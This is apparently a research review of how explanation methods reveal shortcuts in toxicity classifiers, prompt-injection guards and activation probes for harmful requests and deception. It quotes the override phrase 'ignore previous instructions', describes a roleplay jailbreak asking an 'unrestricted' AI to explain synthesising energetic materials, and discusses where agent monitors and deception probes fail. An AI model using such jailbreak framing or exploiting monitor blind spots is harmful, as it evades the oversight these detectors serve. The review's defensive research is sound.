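In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a text encoder, to detect toxic comments. They used Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from about 50 news sites in which each comment has a toxicity rating. They counted a comment as toxic if its rating was at least 0.5, trained the model for one pass over 20,000 comments, and tested it on 4,000 others.

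The classifier labeled 94% of the test comments correctly, but a filter that passed every comment would have scored 92%, because 92% of them were not toxic. The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments (120) and wrongly flagged 3% of the others (118). Dhara and Sheth take the similar counts as a sign that it favors neither kind of error, but the error rates are very different.

They then ran SHAP and Integrated Gradients on examples where the classifier was confident. They report that SHAP concentrates the credit on a few words, such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spreads it over the context. They give two examples for SHAP. The first is a rant about a politician who takes selfies, which the classifier correctly flagged. The second is a false alarm over a sarcastic remark that "Lady" Hillary enjoys looking down on the "deplorable masses". They argue that the classifier relies too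 heavily on single trigger words in false alarms like this one. The example for Integrated Gradients is a comment that the classifier correctly passed as harmless, with a probability of 0.997. Integrated Gradients gave the most credit to "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165).

These examples can't support the comparison because they apply SHAP to two flagged comments and Integrated Gradients to a different one that passed. The contrast may come from the comments instead of the methods, since toxic comments often contain an insult that can receive most of the credit, which harmless comments usually lack. Running both methods on the same comments would have shown whether the methods themselves differ.

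Dhara and Sheth also give little evidence for their account of the errors. They describe the credit in missed comments as weak and diffuse, but show no example. They acknowledge choosing case studies over measuring faithfulness, and they don't report deleting the suspected trigger words to see whether the false alarms disappear. A comment rated just under 0.5 is labeled harmless, so many readers may share the classifier's "error" on the sarcastic remark. SHAP can show which words raised the score, but not whether the classifier or the label is wrong.

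The study offers a reasonable guess that trigger words cause many of the false alarms. Checking this guess would require many harmless comments that contain those words.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

Hate-speech researchers already had such a collection for one kind of word, the names of social groups. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) used it to test a new kind of explanation. They argue that calling a word "important" can mean that it is necessary, so changing it would change the verdict, or that it is sufficient, so keeping it would preserve the verdict whatever the other words are.

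Their example is "I hate women". In a good hate-speech detector, "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful. Formally,

$$N = P\bigl(f(c_{i\leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\bigr)$$

$$S = P\bigl(f(c_{i\leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\bigr)$$

where $c$ is a text similar to the original, $a$ is the word under study, $a'$ is a replacement for it, $y$ is the verdict "hateful" and $y'$ the opposite verdict. The arrow stands for swapping a word in.

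The distinction explains why deletion assigned no importance to "bomb" or "explosive" in a text with both. Each word is sufficient for the flag, so neither is necessary while the other is present, and deletion measures only necessity.

To estimate necessity, Balkır and colleagues mask random groups of words that include the word under study. A language model fills each gap with one to seven tokens, and the classifier labels the rewritten sentence. Necessity is the weighted share of rewrites that change the label, where a rewrite with $k$ masked words has a weight proportional to $1/k$. To estimate sufficiency, they keep the word, mask others, and measure how much more often the classifier flags the rewrites than it would by default. Rewrites that keep only the word under study get the most weight. The method needs about 100 rewrites per word.

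The gap-filling model learned from harmless text only. A model that had also learned from hateful text might fill a gap next to "women" with an insult. The classifier would correctly flag the result, but the explanation would attribute the flag to "women" instead of the insult. Users can read and inspect the rewrites, which for "I hate women" include "I hate crying" and "I hate surprises". Their quality falls as the number of gaps rises.

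Balkır and colleagues tested six classifiers built on the text encoder BERT, two for each of three datasets. One of each pair was trained on "hate" labels and the other on broader "abuse" labels, which don't require the target to be a protected group. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a suite built from hand-written templates. The researchers scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences that the classifiers had correctly flagged. They compared these scores with each classifier's errors on other sentences, including neutral and friendly ones about the same groups.

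For the hate classifier trained on a dataset by Founta, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 in "These women disgust me so much". When the sentence was about Muslims instead, the necessity of "disgust" was only 0.2, meaning the classifier usually still flagged the sentence when something milder replaced that word. "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1. The classifier also flagged 78% of the neutral and friendly sentences about Muslims, compared with 2% of those about women.

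| Training data and labels | Word | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | women | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% |

SHAP gives "Muslims" almost the same credit in the two abuse classifiers in the table, but their sufficiency scores differ, and one flags more than three times as many harmless sentences as the other. In the published averages for all twelve combinations of classifier and group, sufficiency has a correlation of about 0.95 with the false alarm rate, compared with 0.76 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME. However, these are only twelve points from three datasets, and part of the correlation comes from the large gap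 between the two groups.

Necessity is a weaker guide. Balkır and colleagues expected a classifier with low necessity for group names to flag abuse aimed at anyone or anything, and the classifiers with the lowest and highest necessity behaved as expected. The Founta abuse classifier, which has the lowest necessity when the two groups are taken together, flagged 45% of the abuse against unprotected groups such as artists, 72% against individuals and 37% against objects such as cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier, which has the highest, flagged 2%, 0% and 0% of the same three kinds of abuse. But the Vidgen and Davidson abuse classifiers both have a necessity of about 0.82, and they flagged 61% and 28% of the abuse against individuals. Calling these flags errors is also odd, since a classifier trained to detect abuse should presumably flag "I will hurt you".

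Earlier research had already established the bias against group names, which is why Balkır and colleagues looked at those words. HateCheck's harmless sentences would also have exposed the 78% without explanation scores. But sufficiency still tracked the errors on harmless sentences, even though they calculated it from correct decisions about hateful ones. A developer who has no ready-made test sentences could therefore write some for words with surprisingly high sufficiency.

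### Harmless prompts with an attacker's vocabulary

Later studies of prompt injection use cruder versions of the same two tests, feeding a classifier a single word or deleting the suspicious words. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" into the text a chatbot reads. Small classifiers called prompt guards screen for these attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) showed that several guards also flag innocent questions, such as whether a programmer can ignore a warning in some code.

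To find trigger words, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in two collections, one of attacks and one of ordinary requests, and picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, filtered the list, and three people with security expertise rated the remaining words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and people reviewed them. Li and Liu named this test set NotInject.

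ProtectAIv2, an open-source guard, wrongly flagged 24% of the prompts with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. Two other guards, Deepset and Fmops, flagged about 95% of the whole set, but they also flagged about two-thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words can explain only part of their errors.

The study includes an explanation, a picture of ProtectAIv2's attention weights, which are the numbers inside the network that set how much each token draws on the others. In the question about the code warning, "ignore" has by far the largest weight. The test set is much better evidence, because the picture covers only one sentence and a large attention weight doesn't by itself show that changing the word would change the verdict.

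Li and Liu came closer to discovering a shortcut when they built their own guard, InjecGuard. After training it once, they ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flags reveals a bias. This is a test of sufficiency with the rest of the text removed, and it doesn't require a list of suspected tokens. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts around the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the guard from scratch. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks it caught went from 76% to 77%.

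The repair suggests that the search had found real shortcuts. The size of the gain is less certain. The same language model, given the same instructions, wrote both the test prompts and the extra training prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the classifier learning that model's style. The search also misses shortcuts that depend on a combination of words. The invented classifier that reacts mainly to "ignore" and "instructions" together would pass this check, because neither word alone takes its score past a threshold of 0.5.

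### Taking the trigger words out again

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran five guards on the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words, then removed the trigger words and ran the guards again. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each guard flagged.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with three trigger words | The same prompts without them |
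|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Li and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that inserting a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50%. Each prompt contains three trigger words, only ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard show a rise of that size, and the ordinary prompts are different ones, taken from other collections. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because they use the same prompts with and without the trigger words.

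Removing the words cleared about 34 of the 113 prompts for ProtectAIv2, so the words were necessary for more than half of its false alarms. Removal cleared about 12 prompts for LakeraGuard and one for Deepset. LakeraGuard still flagged nearly half of the prompts, which suggests that something else about them matters. Language or topic might be responsible, since about a quarter of the three-word prompts belong to the set's multilingual category and more than a third are technical. Removal can also damage a sentence. A question about whether someone can ignore a warning makes little sense without "ignore", though Li and colleagues treat the meaning as unchanged.

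LakeraGuard's jump from 9.1% on ordinary prompts to 58.5% on these 113 is also in doubt, because the two figures may come from different versions of the product. Li and Liu had earlier measured a false-alarm rate of 20% on the same 113 prompts, though their figure for ProtectAIv2, 54%, matches the later one. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, so its maker may have changed it between the studies. Both studies report the same 9.1% rate on ordinary prompts, so Li and colleagues may have reused the older figure.

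A cleaner test would use minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the feature being tested. Li and colleagues describe inserting a trigger word into a harmless prompt and a random technical term of similar length into a copy. They report that only the trigger words increase refusals, but give no figures for the random terms. Trigger sensitivity also seems avoidable, since the first version of Meta's PromptGuard flagged all 113 prompts in Li and Liu's test and the second flagged 13.

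Some shortcuts don't depend on particular words. Li and colleagues also tested chatbots that developers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, by putting two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. A Mistral model with a defence called SecAlign failed to give a usable answer to about 1% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones, compared with 3% and 2% without the defence. The model was reacting to position, but an attribution method that scores only words would have to attribute the effect to the words of the second question. Researchers can detect the effect by comparing failure rates for the two positions.

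### Four methods and a detector of web attacks

In the master's thesis *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models*, Marmello (2025) tried four explanation methods on two classifiers based on RoBERTa, without a ready-made list of trigger words. One classifier, which serves as a reference case, identifies the programming language of a piece of code with an accuracy above 99.9%. The other sorts HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers, into 21 categories, most of them types of attack. It learned from about 600,000 private examples and did well on them, but did poorly on 258 new attacks that language models had written and Marmello had checked.

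For one of these requests, LIME attributed the classifier's label mostly to the word "filename", and SHAP picked out the same word. The request was an attempt to make the server load a file from elsewhere, but the classifier had labelled it as directory traversal, an attempt to reach files outside the permitted folder. When Marmello deleted "filename", the label changed to "Other". For another request, LIME attributed the label "code execution" almost entirely to "php", a term that shows only that the request involves a PHP file or script.

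Here the explanation did find the shortcut, and deleting the word confirmed that the classification depended on it. The thesis reports that other requests behaved similarly but gives no count. Because all 258 test requests were attacks, the experiment can't show how often the classifier would flag a harmless request containing "filename".

The same methods were less helpful for describing the classifiers as a whole. On small handmade snippets, LIME and SHAP suggested that the code classifier relies on keywords such as Python's "def". Marmello then averaged the credit each word received over 360 real functions, 60 in each of six languages. Keywords appeared among LIME's top five words for only two of the languages, and Marmello concluded that the handmade snippets had created the earlier impression.

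A word's average covers only the places where it occurs, so a rare word with one high score can outrank a keyword that contributes moderately to almost every function. In Java, "double" appeared only once but ranked second, with an average of 0.23, and the top word for Go was "MockTracer". We can't determine from such a list whether the classifier usually relies on keywords.

TCAV, which tests for human-defined concepts, did worse. It needs inputs of equal length, so Marmello tried cutting texts short, padding them, and averaging the activations over all tokens. Only averaging produced any concepts that differed significantly from random examples. Even then, their scores varied a lot between runs, and the vector for "path traversal" didn't respond to a request that plainly contained one. Marmello concludes that TCAV doesn't suit language, which seems too broad a conclusion to draw from three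 improvised adaptations and, for the web attacks, only about 50 examples per concept.

The fourth method, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), doesn't require anyone to choose the concepts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and an analyst interprets it by reading the tokens that activate it most. Marmello checked selected features by removing those tokens from the input and comparing the effect with that of removing random tokens, a control that Islam and Surdeanu's masking test lacked. Marmello reports that SAE features pick out groups of related tokens that contribute to the classifier's verdict. A person still has to decide whether such a group is a shortcut, because tokens with related meanings may be what a good detector should use.

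## What do explanations show about classifiers that read a model's internal activations?

A probe scores a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, and those numbers have no names. An analyst can still use LIME or SHAP to see which words changed the score. To learn what the probe detects inside the model, researchers usually first translate the activations into SAE features, the rarely active directions that Marmello used to inspect a web attack detector. The resulting lists of features are much easier to read than a vector of weights, but a different list would often have fit the same data about as well. The clearest findings so far about what probes detect have come from testing them on unfamiliar data.

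### From a vector to a list of named features

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the model's activations. The score depends only on how far the activation vector extends along the direction of the weights, so moving the vector at right angles to that direction leaves the score unchanged. For example, with two activations weighted 3 and 1, raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 3 changes the score by $3 - 3 = 0$.

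A person can learn very little from reading the weights directly, because a single activation usually takes part in many unrelated concepts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, therefore trained a second probe on SAE features. For Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the SAE turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active at a given token. Feature $j$ contributes its activation $a_j$ times its weight $w_j$ to the weighted sum. This contribution equals the deletion credit compared with a reference in which the feature is off, which is a natural choice because so few features are active.

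One of Fomin's examples is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safety training. It asks the chatbot to play ARIA, an AI from a parallel universe without restrictions, and to explain how to synthesise "energetic materials". The probe gave it a score of 0.896, with a threshold of 0.5. These are seven of the ten largest contributions:

| Label of the feature | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
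|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic roleplay | 9.84 | 1.62 | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 17.55 | 0.77 | 13.44 |
| Non-English text or encoding | 1.77 | 6.09 | 10.79 |
| Dual-mode jailbreaks | 4.04 | 1.00 | 4.05 |
| Chemicals and explosives | 3.22 | 0.98 | 3.16 |
| "Ignore safety" | 3.88 | 0.64 | 2.50 |
| Garbled characters | 1.92 | 1.18 | 2.27 |

Fomin takes the list as a sign that the probe correctly identifies several marks of an attack, but only some of the labels fit the prompt well. The prompt is in plain English and has nothing to do with minors, yet four of the top ten features are labelled as non-English text, garbled characters, multilingual text and inappropriate content involving minors. These four supply 17.6 of the 59.7 points that the ten add. The labels summarise the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so they may describe its weaker activations badly.

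The list also omits the constant and the contributions of all other features. A score of 0.896 corresponds to a weighted sum of 2.15, so if the score and the listed contributions come from the same probe, these omitted terms must together subtract about 57.5. Each of the ten listed contributions is larger than 2.15, so switching off any one of those features, whether "garbled characters" or "toxic roleplay", would take the score below the threshold and remove the flag.

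### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin's main experiment tests whether probes still work on prompts from a new source. It uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The benign ones include office emails and ordinary instructions.

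Researchers usually test such a probe by cross-validation. They pool all the datasets, train on four-fifths of the prompts, test on the rest, and repeat until every prompt has been tested. A probe on Llama's raw activations reached an AUC of 0.996 this way. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. Fomin then merged two datasets that share the same set-up and tested the probe on each dataset after training it on the others. The AUC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912, which means the probe ranked about 9% of malicious-benign pairs wrongly, up from 0.4%.

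This is probably because a probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so for those eleven the dataset determines the label. A classifier trained on the SAE features identified the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with about 6% for guessing. But single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, because Fomin also found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with benign prompts.

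The drop in AUC was similar on Gemma-3-27B, at 8.0 points, and about twice as large on two smaller Qwen models. Results differed much more between datasets than these averages show. The probe on Llama caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. Even these results may overstate the probe's performance, because the training data often still included a similar dataset. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, the average detection rate for the two fell from 71% to 45%.

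### Which features were shortcuts?

The held-out test shows that the probe does worse on new sources, but not which features are responsible. To look for them, Fomin compares each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after each dataset is left out:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the weight when dataset $i$ is missing from training. The result, $r_j$, is the feature's retention. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Its weight stays between 1.8 and 2.1 in most of the repeated trainings but drops to 0.4 when one email dataset is missing. Its retention is 0.2, because only the worst case counts. A negative retention means the weight changed sign.

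Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama were shortcuts (28%), and 22 of the 50 on Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and doubles to 56% with 0.7. It also rises with the number of features considered, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200.

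Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so a developer who checked only how often they were active would have trusted them. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out.

A feature can have low retention and still be related to danger. Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, accounts for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset. It also supplies nearly all the password attacks in the benchmark, so a feature that correctly detects such attacks would lose its weight without Mosscap. But every Mosscap prompt also begins with the same instructions and secret password. The feature might be responding to those instead, and its retention would be low either way. The measure also misses shortcuts that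 many datasets share. If most collections of attacks were written in a similar style, a feature for that style would keep its weight whichever dataset was left out.

### Removing them changed almost nothing

If the shortcuts caused the poor results on new datasets, removing them should help. When Fomin removed all 14, the average AUC on held-out datasets of mixed prompts fell by 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. On Gemma, removing the 22 shortcuts raised accuracy by 0.7 points, far too little to close the gap.

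Fomin concludes that other features compensate for the missing ones, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. This matters for anyone who uses an SAE explanation to decide what to fix in a probe. A feature can have a large weight and depend on one dataset, yet barely affect the probe's performance, because the remaining features carry the same information.

The problem may be hard to remove because the directions that identify a dataset also seem to carry some of the information about attacks. In a further experiment, Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's raw activations that best distinguish the datasets and removed them before training the probe. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Five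 standard remedies, including several ways of weighting the datasets or classes differently in training, did not close the gap either.

### Do the re-ranked explanations show more?

Fomin also uses retention to re-rank the features in each explanation. The original ranking multiplies a feature's activation by its weight, and the new one also multiplies by retention, $a_j w_j r_j$, so that features tied to one dataset move down. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. Fomin presents this difference as confirmation that the method filters out artefacts of the datasets.

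The result follows almost entirely from the formula. If one feature has a contribution of 3 and a retention of 0.2, and another has a contribution of 2 and a retention of 1, multiplying gives 0.6 and 2, so the second feature now ranks above the first. Multiplying the contributions by random numbers instead would produce the same pattern, with lower random numbers for the demoted features than for the promoted ones.

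Four other measures provide better support, and all of them favour the features with high retention. These features separate malicious from benign prompts more clearly, for example, and are active at more similar rates across attack datasets. But Fomin calculated these measures on the same 18 datasets, and a feature that matters in only one dataset will almost inevitably look inconsistent across them. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the re-ranked lists more accurate or useful. One could test this by showing reviewers both kinds of list and seeing which helps them predict the probe's errors on an unseen dataset.

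Re-ranking also makes the explanation less faithful to the classifier. The contributions and the constant add up to the weighted sum behind the score, but the re-ranked values don't. Suppose a feature for email formatting pushed a harmless message over the threshold. The ordinary list would put this feature near the top, but the re-ranked list might drop it, even though removing the feature would still cancel the alarm. A reviewer who wants to know why the false alarm happened needs the ordinary list. Adding a column to that list for each feature's retention would let the reviewer see both values.

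### What the readable version costs

On Llama, the SAE probe is also less accurate than the raw-activation probe it is supposed to make readable. With whole datasets held out, its AUC was 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the raw probe. Those two probes use different layers, but a raw probe on the SAE's own layer was also much more accurate (82.3% against 74.5%), so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference. The list of features for the ARIA prompt therefore explains a weaker classifier than the one a developer would probably choose.

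An earlier comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, which Fomin cites, also found that SAE probes did worse than raw ones, in 98% of the settings across 113 tasks. But on Gemma-3-27B, Fomin found that the SAE probe was more accurate than the raw one (76.2% against 68.3%). On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the raw probe was slightly ahead overall (83.0% against 81.2%), but the SAE probe caught all of the InjecAgent attacks, while the raw probe on the same layer caught only 29%. How much performance the more readable SAE probe loses, if any, evidently depends on the model, the SAE and the kind of attack, so a developer has to measure it in each case.

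*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that inspects SAE features just before each step. One probe predicts whether the agent needs a software tool for the step, and another predicts whether the tool call will carry low, medium or high risk. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that a probe on raw activations predicts better, but they prefer SAE features because an auditor can trace a warning to specific labeled features. The risk labels come from groups of keywords. For instance, looking something up counts as low risk, while logging in, sending messages or executing dangerous commands counts as high risk. Even a perfect explanation of the risk probe would therefore show what predicts the keyword rule, which may differ from what makes an action dangerous.

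An analyst can also keep the raw probe and use the SAE only to interpret it. The SAE approximates the activation vector $h$ as a sum of directions $d_j$, each multiplied by the feature's activation, plus an error $e$. The raw probe's weighted sum then splits into

$$w \cdot h = \sum_j a_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot e$$

with any constant in the SAE counted as part of $e$. The last term is the part of the score that the SAE features don't account for. If it is large, the list of features explains the score poorly, however sensible its labels look.

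### The same probe on a changed model

Probes depend on a model's internal representation, which further training changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested how this affects probes for harmful requests. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on a stronger model's written reasoning.

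The training prompts came from XSTest, which Islam and Surdeanu used to count false alarms. XSTest also contains unsafe prompts with the same alarming words as the harmless ones. For each model, Tsatsos computed the average activations for the safe and the unsafe prompts, then found the direction from one average to the other. This direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, yet the AUC of the transferred probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a second collection, OR-Bench, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

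A probe can still work after a rotation of 35 degrees. If the two groups of activations formed round clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the new direction would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, which is 82% at 35 degrees. On the DeepSeek models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation may have been in directions at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score, though the uncertainty in these percentages is wide. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the change wasn't specific to harmfulness.

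The size of the rotation is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and comparing weights can be just as misleading. The new probes that Tsatsos trained on the DeepSeek models had weights roughly 40 to 48 degrees from those of the original probes, although both sets performed almost equally well. It isn't clear how much of this angle comes from the change of model, because the study did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model would differ.

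Tsatsos also tried to interpret the direction by using the model's output layer to find the vocabulary words that best match it. For one Qwen model, the words on the unsafe side included "anonymous", "sex", "rape" and "contraception". For two other models, the method produced only fragments of words. Tsatsos does not treat these lists as evidence, and they do little to show whether the probe detects harm or just sensitive topics.

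OR-Bench is a better test of that. It contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of these, along with 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. A classifier that saw only the text did much worse than the probes on XSTest, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, its AUC was 0.64, close to the weakest probe's 0.67. The probes' false alarm rate on harmful-sounding prompts rose to between 38% and 68% on the DeepSeek models, so a probe with a stable AUC may still need a new threshold after a model update.

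### Lies, sarcasm and lines in a play

Deception is harder to define than a harmful request, and probes for it can learn to detect whatever the training examples of lying have in common. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Other researchers had trained one on replies to instructions to be honest or deceptive about a fact, and the other on role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie.

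Gupta and colleagues wrote situations that resemble deception but in which the model misleads nobody, so every flag is a false alarm. In one, the user asks for a sarcastic remark about the Mona Lisa. In another, the model plays an actor rehearsing a student's made-up excuse for late work. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the replies that involved sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" or the recital of a scripted lie, but less than 36% of those in which the model translated or paraphrased a lie from a piece of fiction.

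These results rule out the idea that the probes detect an intention to deceive the user, but it is less clear what the probes detect instead. A probe that reacted to lies in the text should also have reacted to the translations. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all the words of a reply, and their example paraphrase opens and closes with remarks about the rewriting task. Such remarks may have diluted the effect of the lie. The rate was also below 36% when the model spoke as a visiting alien, but the alien in their example correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of these replies may not have contained a falsehood.

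The two probes disagreed most about replies from a medieval peasant who sincerely holds false beliefs. The probe trained on role-plays flagged 96% of these replies, and the one trained on instructions flagged 4%. Although the probes shared a name and purpose, they had evidently learned different things. Gupta and colleagues warn that their findings cover two probes on one model and may not generalise. Still, the recital shows how a plausible explanation could mislead a reviewer. If a list of SAE features for that false alarm began with one labelled "lying", most people would accept it, because the words are a lie and only the situation makes them harmless.

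### Why another list of features might do as well

Researchers often keep explanations short by training sparse probes, which use only a few features. They add an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights, to the training objective. This pushes most weights to zero. The method works well when features carry separate information, but activations often rise and fall together.

Suppose features A and B are exact copies and a probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. It can put all the weight on A, all of it on B, or 1 on each. All three options give every prompt the same score and have the same L1 penalty, because the absolute weights add up to 2. If A and B are only nearly identical, small random differences in the training sample determine which one the probe keeps.

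Another common penalty, L2, adds up the squares of the weights. Putting the full weight of 2 on one copy gives a penalty of $2^2 = 4$, but splitting it equally gives $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so the probe uses both copies. This can reverse a ranking, so that an unrelated feature C with a weight of 1.5 ranks second to A in the sparse probe but ahead of both copies in the L2 probe.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, they looked for individual neurons that predict whether the model will hallucinate, or make up a wrong answer. On three sets of questions, a sparse probe selected between 4 and 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons. It predicted hallucinations very well on biomedical questions (AUC 0.97) but only weakly on general web questions (AUC 0.63).

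Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in the runs they examined had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When they retrained the probe on random resamples of the data, two selections had on average 45% to 69% of their combined neurons in common. With an L2 penalty, between 0% and 25% of the selected neurons also ranked near the top. So a handful of neurons can predict hallucination, but it isn't located only in these particular neurons.

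Their experiment concerns neurons and hallucination, but the same arithmetic applies to any probe with correlated features. Tatsat and Shater note that SAE features are often correlated too, and they choose among L1, L2 and mixed regularization for their monitor. This choice can affect which features an auditor sees. Correlation may also explain part of Fomin's results. When one dataset is missing, a feature can lose its weight to a near-copy, so its retention is low although the information remains in the probe. A high weight can also belong to a suppressor feature, which carries no information about danger by itself but cancels noise in another feature.

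### From a high score to the effect of an intervention

Researchers often choose sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by how well they predict a behaviour, then switch those features off or turn them up to change the behaviour. This assumes that a feature that predicts a behaviour well also has a large effect on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this assumption in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, using the probability that a language model gives a particular answer.

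In one example from Guo and colleagues, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical importance method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They selected this example after the fact, but their overall results were similar. When they used linear probes to predict whether removing a single feature would raise or lower the answer's probability, the predictions were right in only 17% to 35% of cases across four combinations of model and SAE. Predictions from the model's gradient were right in 91% to 97% of cases.

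A success rate below one half is not necessarily worse than guessing, because a probe can also predict zero effect, which has no direction. The probes used only the last position in the text, while the experiment removed features from nearly every position. If a feature is active only earlier in the text, the probe predicts no effect, which presumably accounts for many of the failures.

Better statistics don't solve this problem. Suppose a model's output is $2A$, so removing $B$ would not change it. If $B$ equals $A$ in every prompt, a regression on $B$ alone still gives a slope of 2, which wrongly suggests that removing $B$ would lower the output. No statistical analysis of these prompts can reveal the error, because $A$ and $B$ never vary separately. The gradient can reveal it because it comes from the model's own computation. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this point that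 covers correlations, differences between averages and the weights of probes.

If an engineer removes one SAE feature from an SAE probe's input, the probe's weighted sum changes by exactly that feature's contribution, so the explanation perfectly predicts the effect on the monitor. Tatsat and Shater run this kind of test by setting the top features to zero and reapplying their probes, but they note that it doesn't show whether those features cause the agent's decision to use a tool. To find out whether suppressing the features would prevent a dangerous tool call, an engineer would have to suppress them while the agent is running and see what it does.

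## Is a classifier that explains itself more trustworthy?

In every case so far, an analyst had to extract the explanation from a finished classifier. Some developers instead build classifiers that highlight words as the basis for a verdict, write out reasons for it, or consist of a rule short enough to read. An explanation makes a flag easier to review. But highlighted words and written reasons are also outputs of a trained model, and they may not describe how it reached its verdict. A readable rule does describe this, provided the reader knows what its terms mean.

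### How LEG learned which words to highlight

LEG, the small prompt classifier with a second output layer that marks unsafe words, needed training prompts with those words already marked. The public datasets label only whole prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu used the language model GPT-4o-mini to mark the words. Because language models tend to accept the premise of a question, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini both why each prompt is considered safe and why it is considered unsafe, and each time requested the words that led to the answer.

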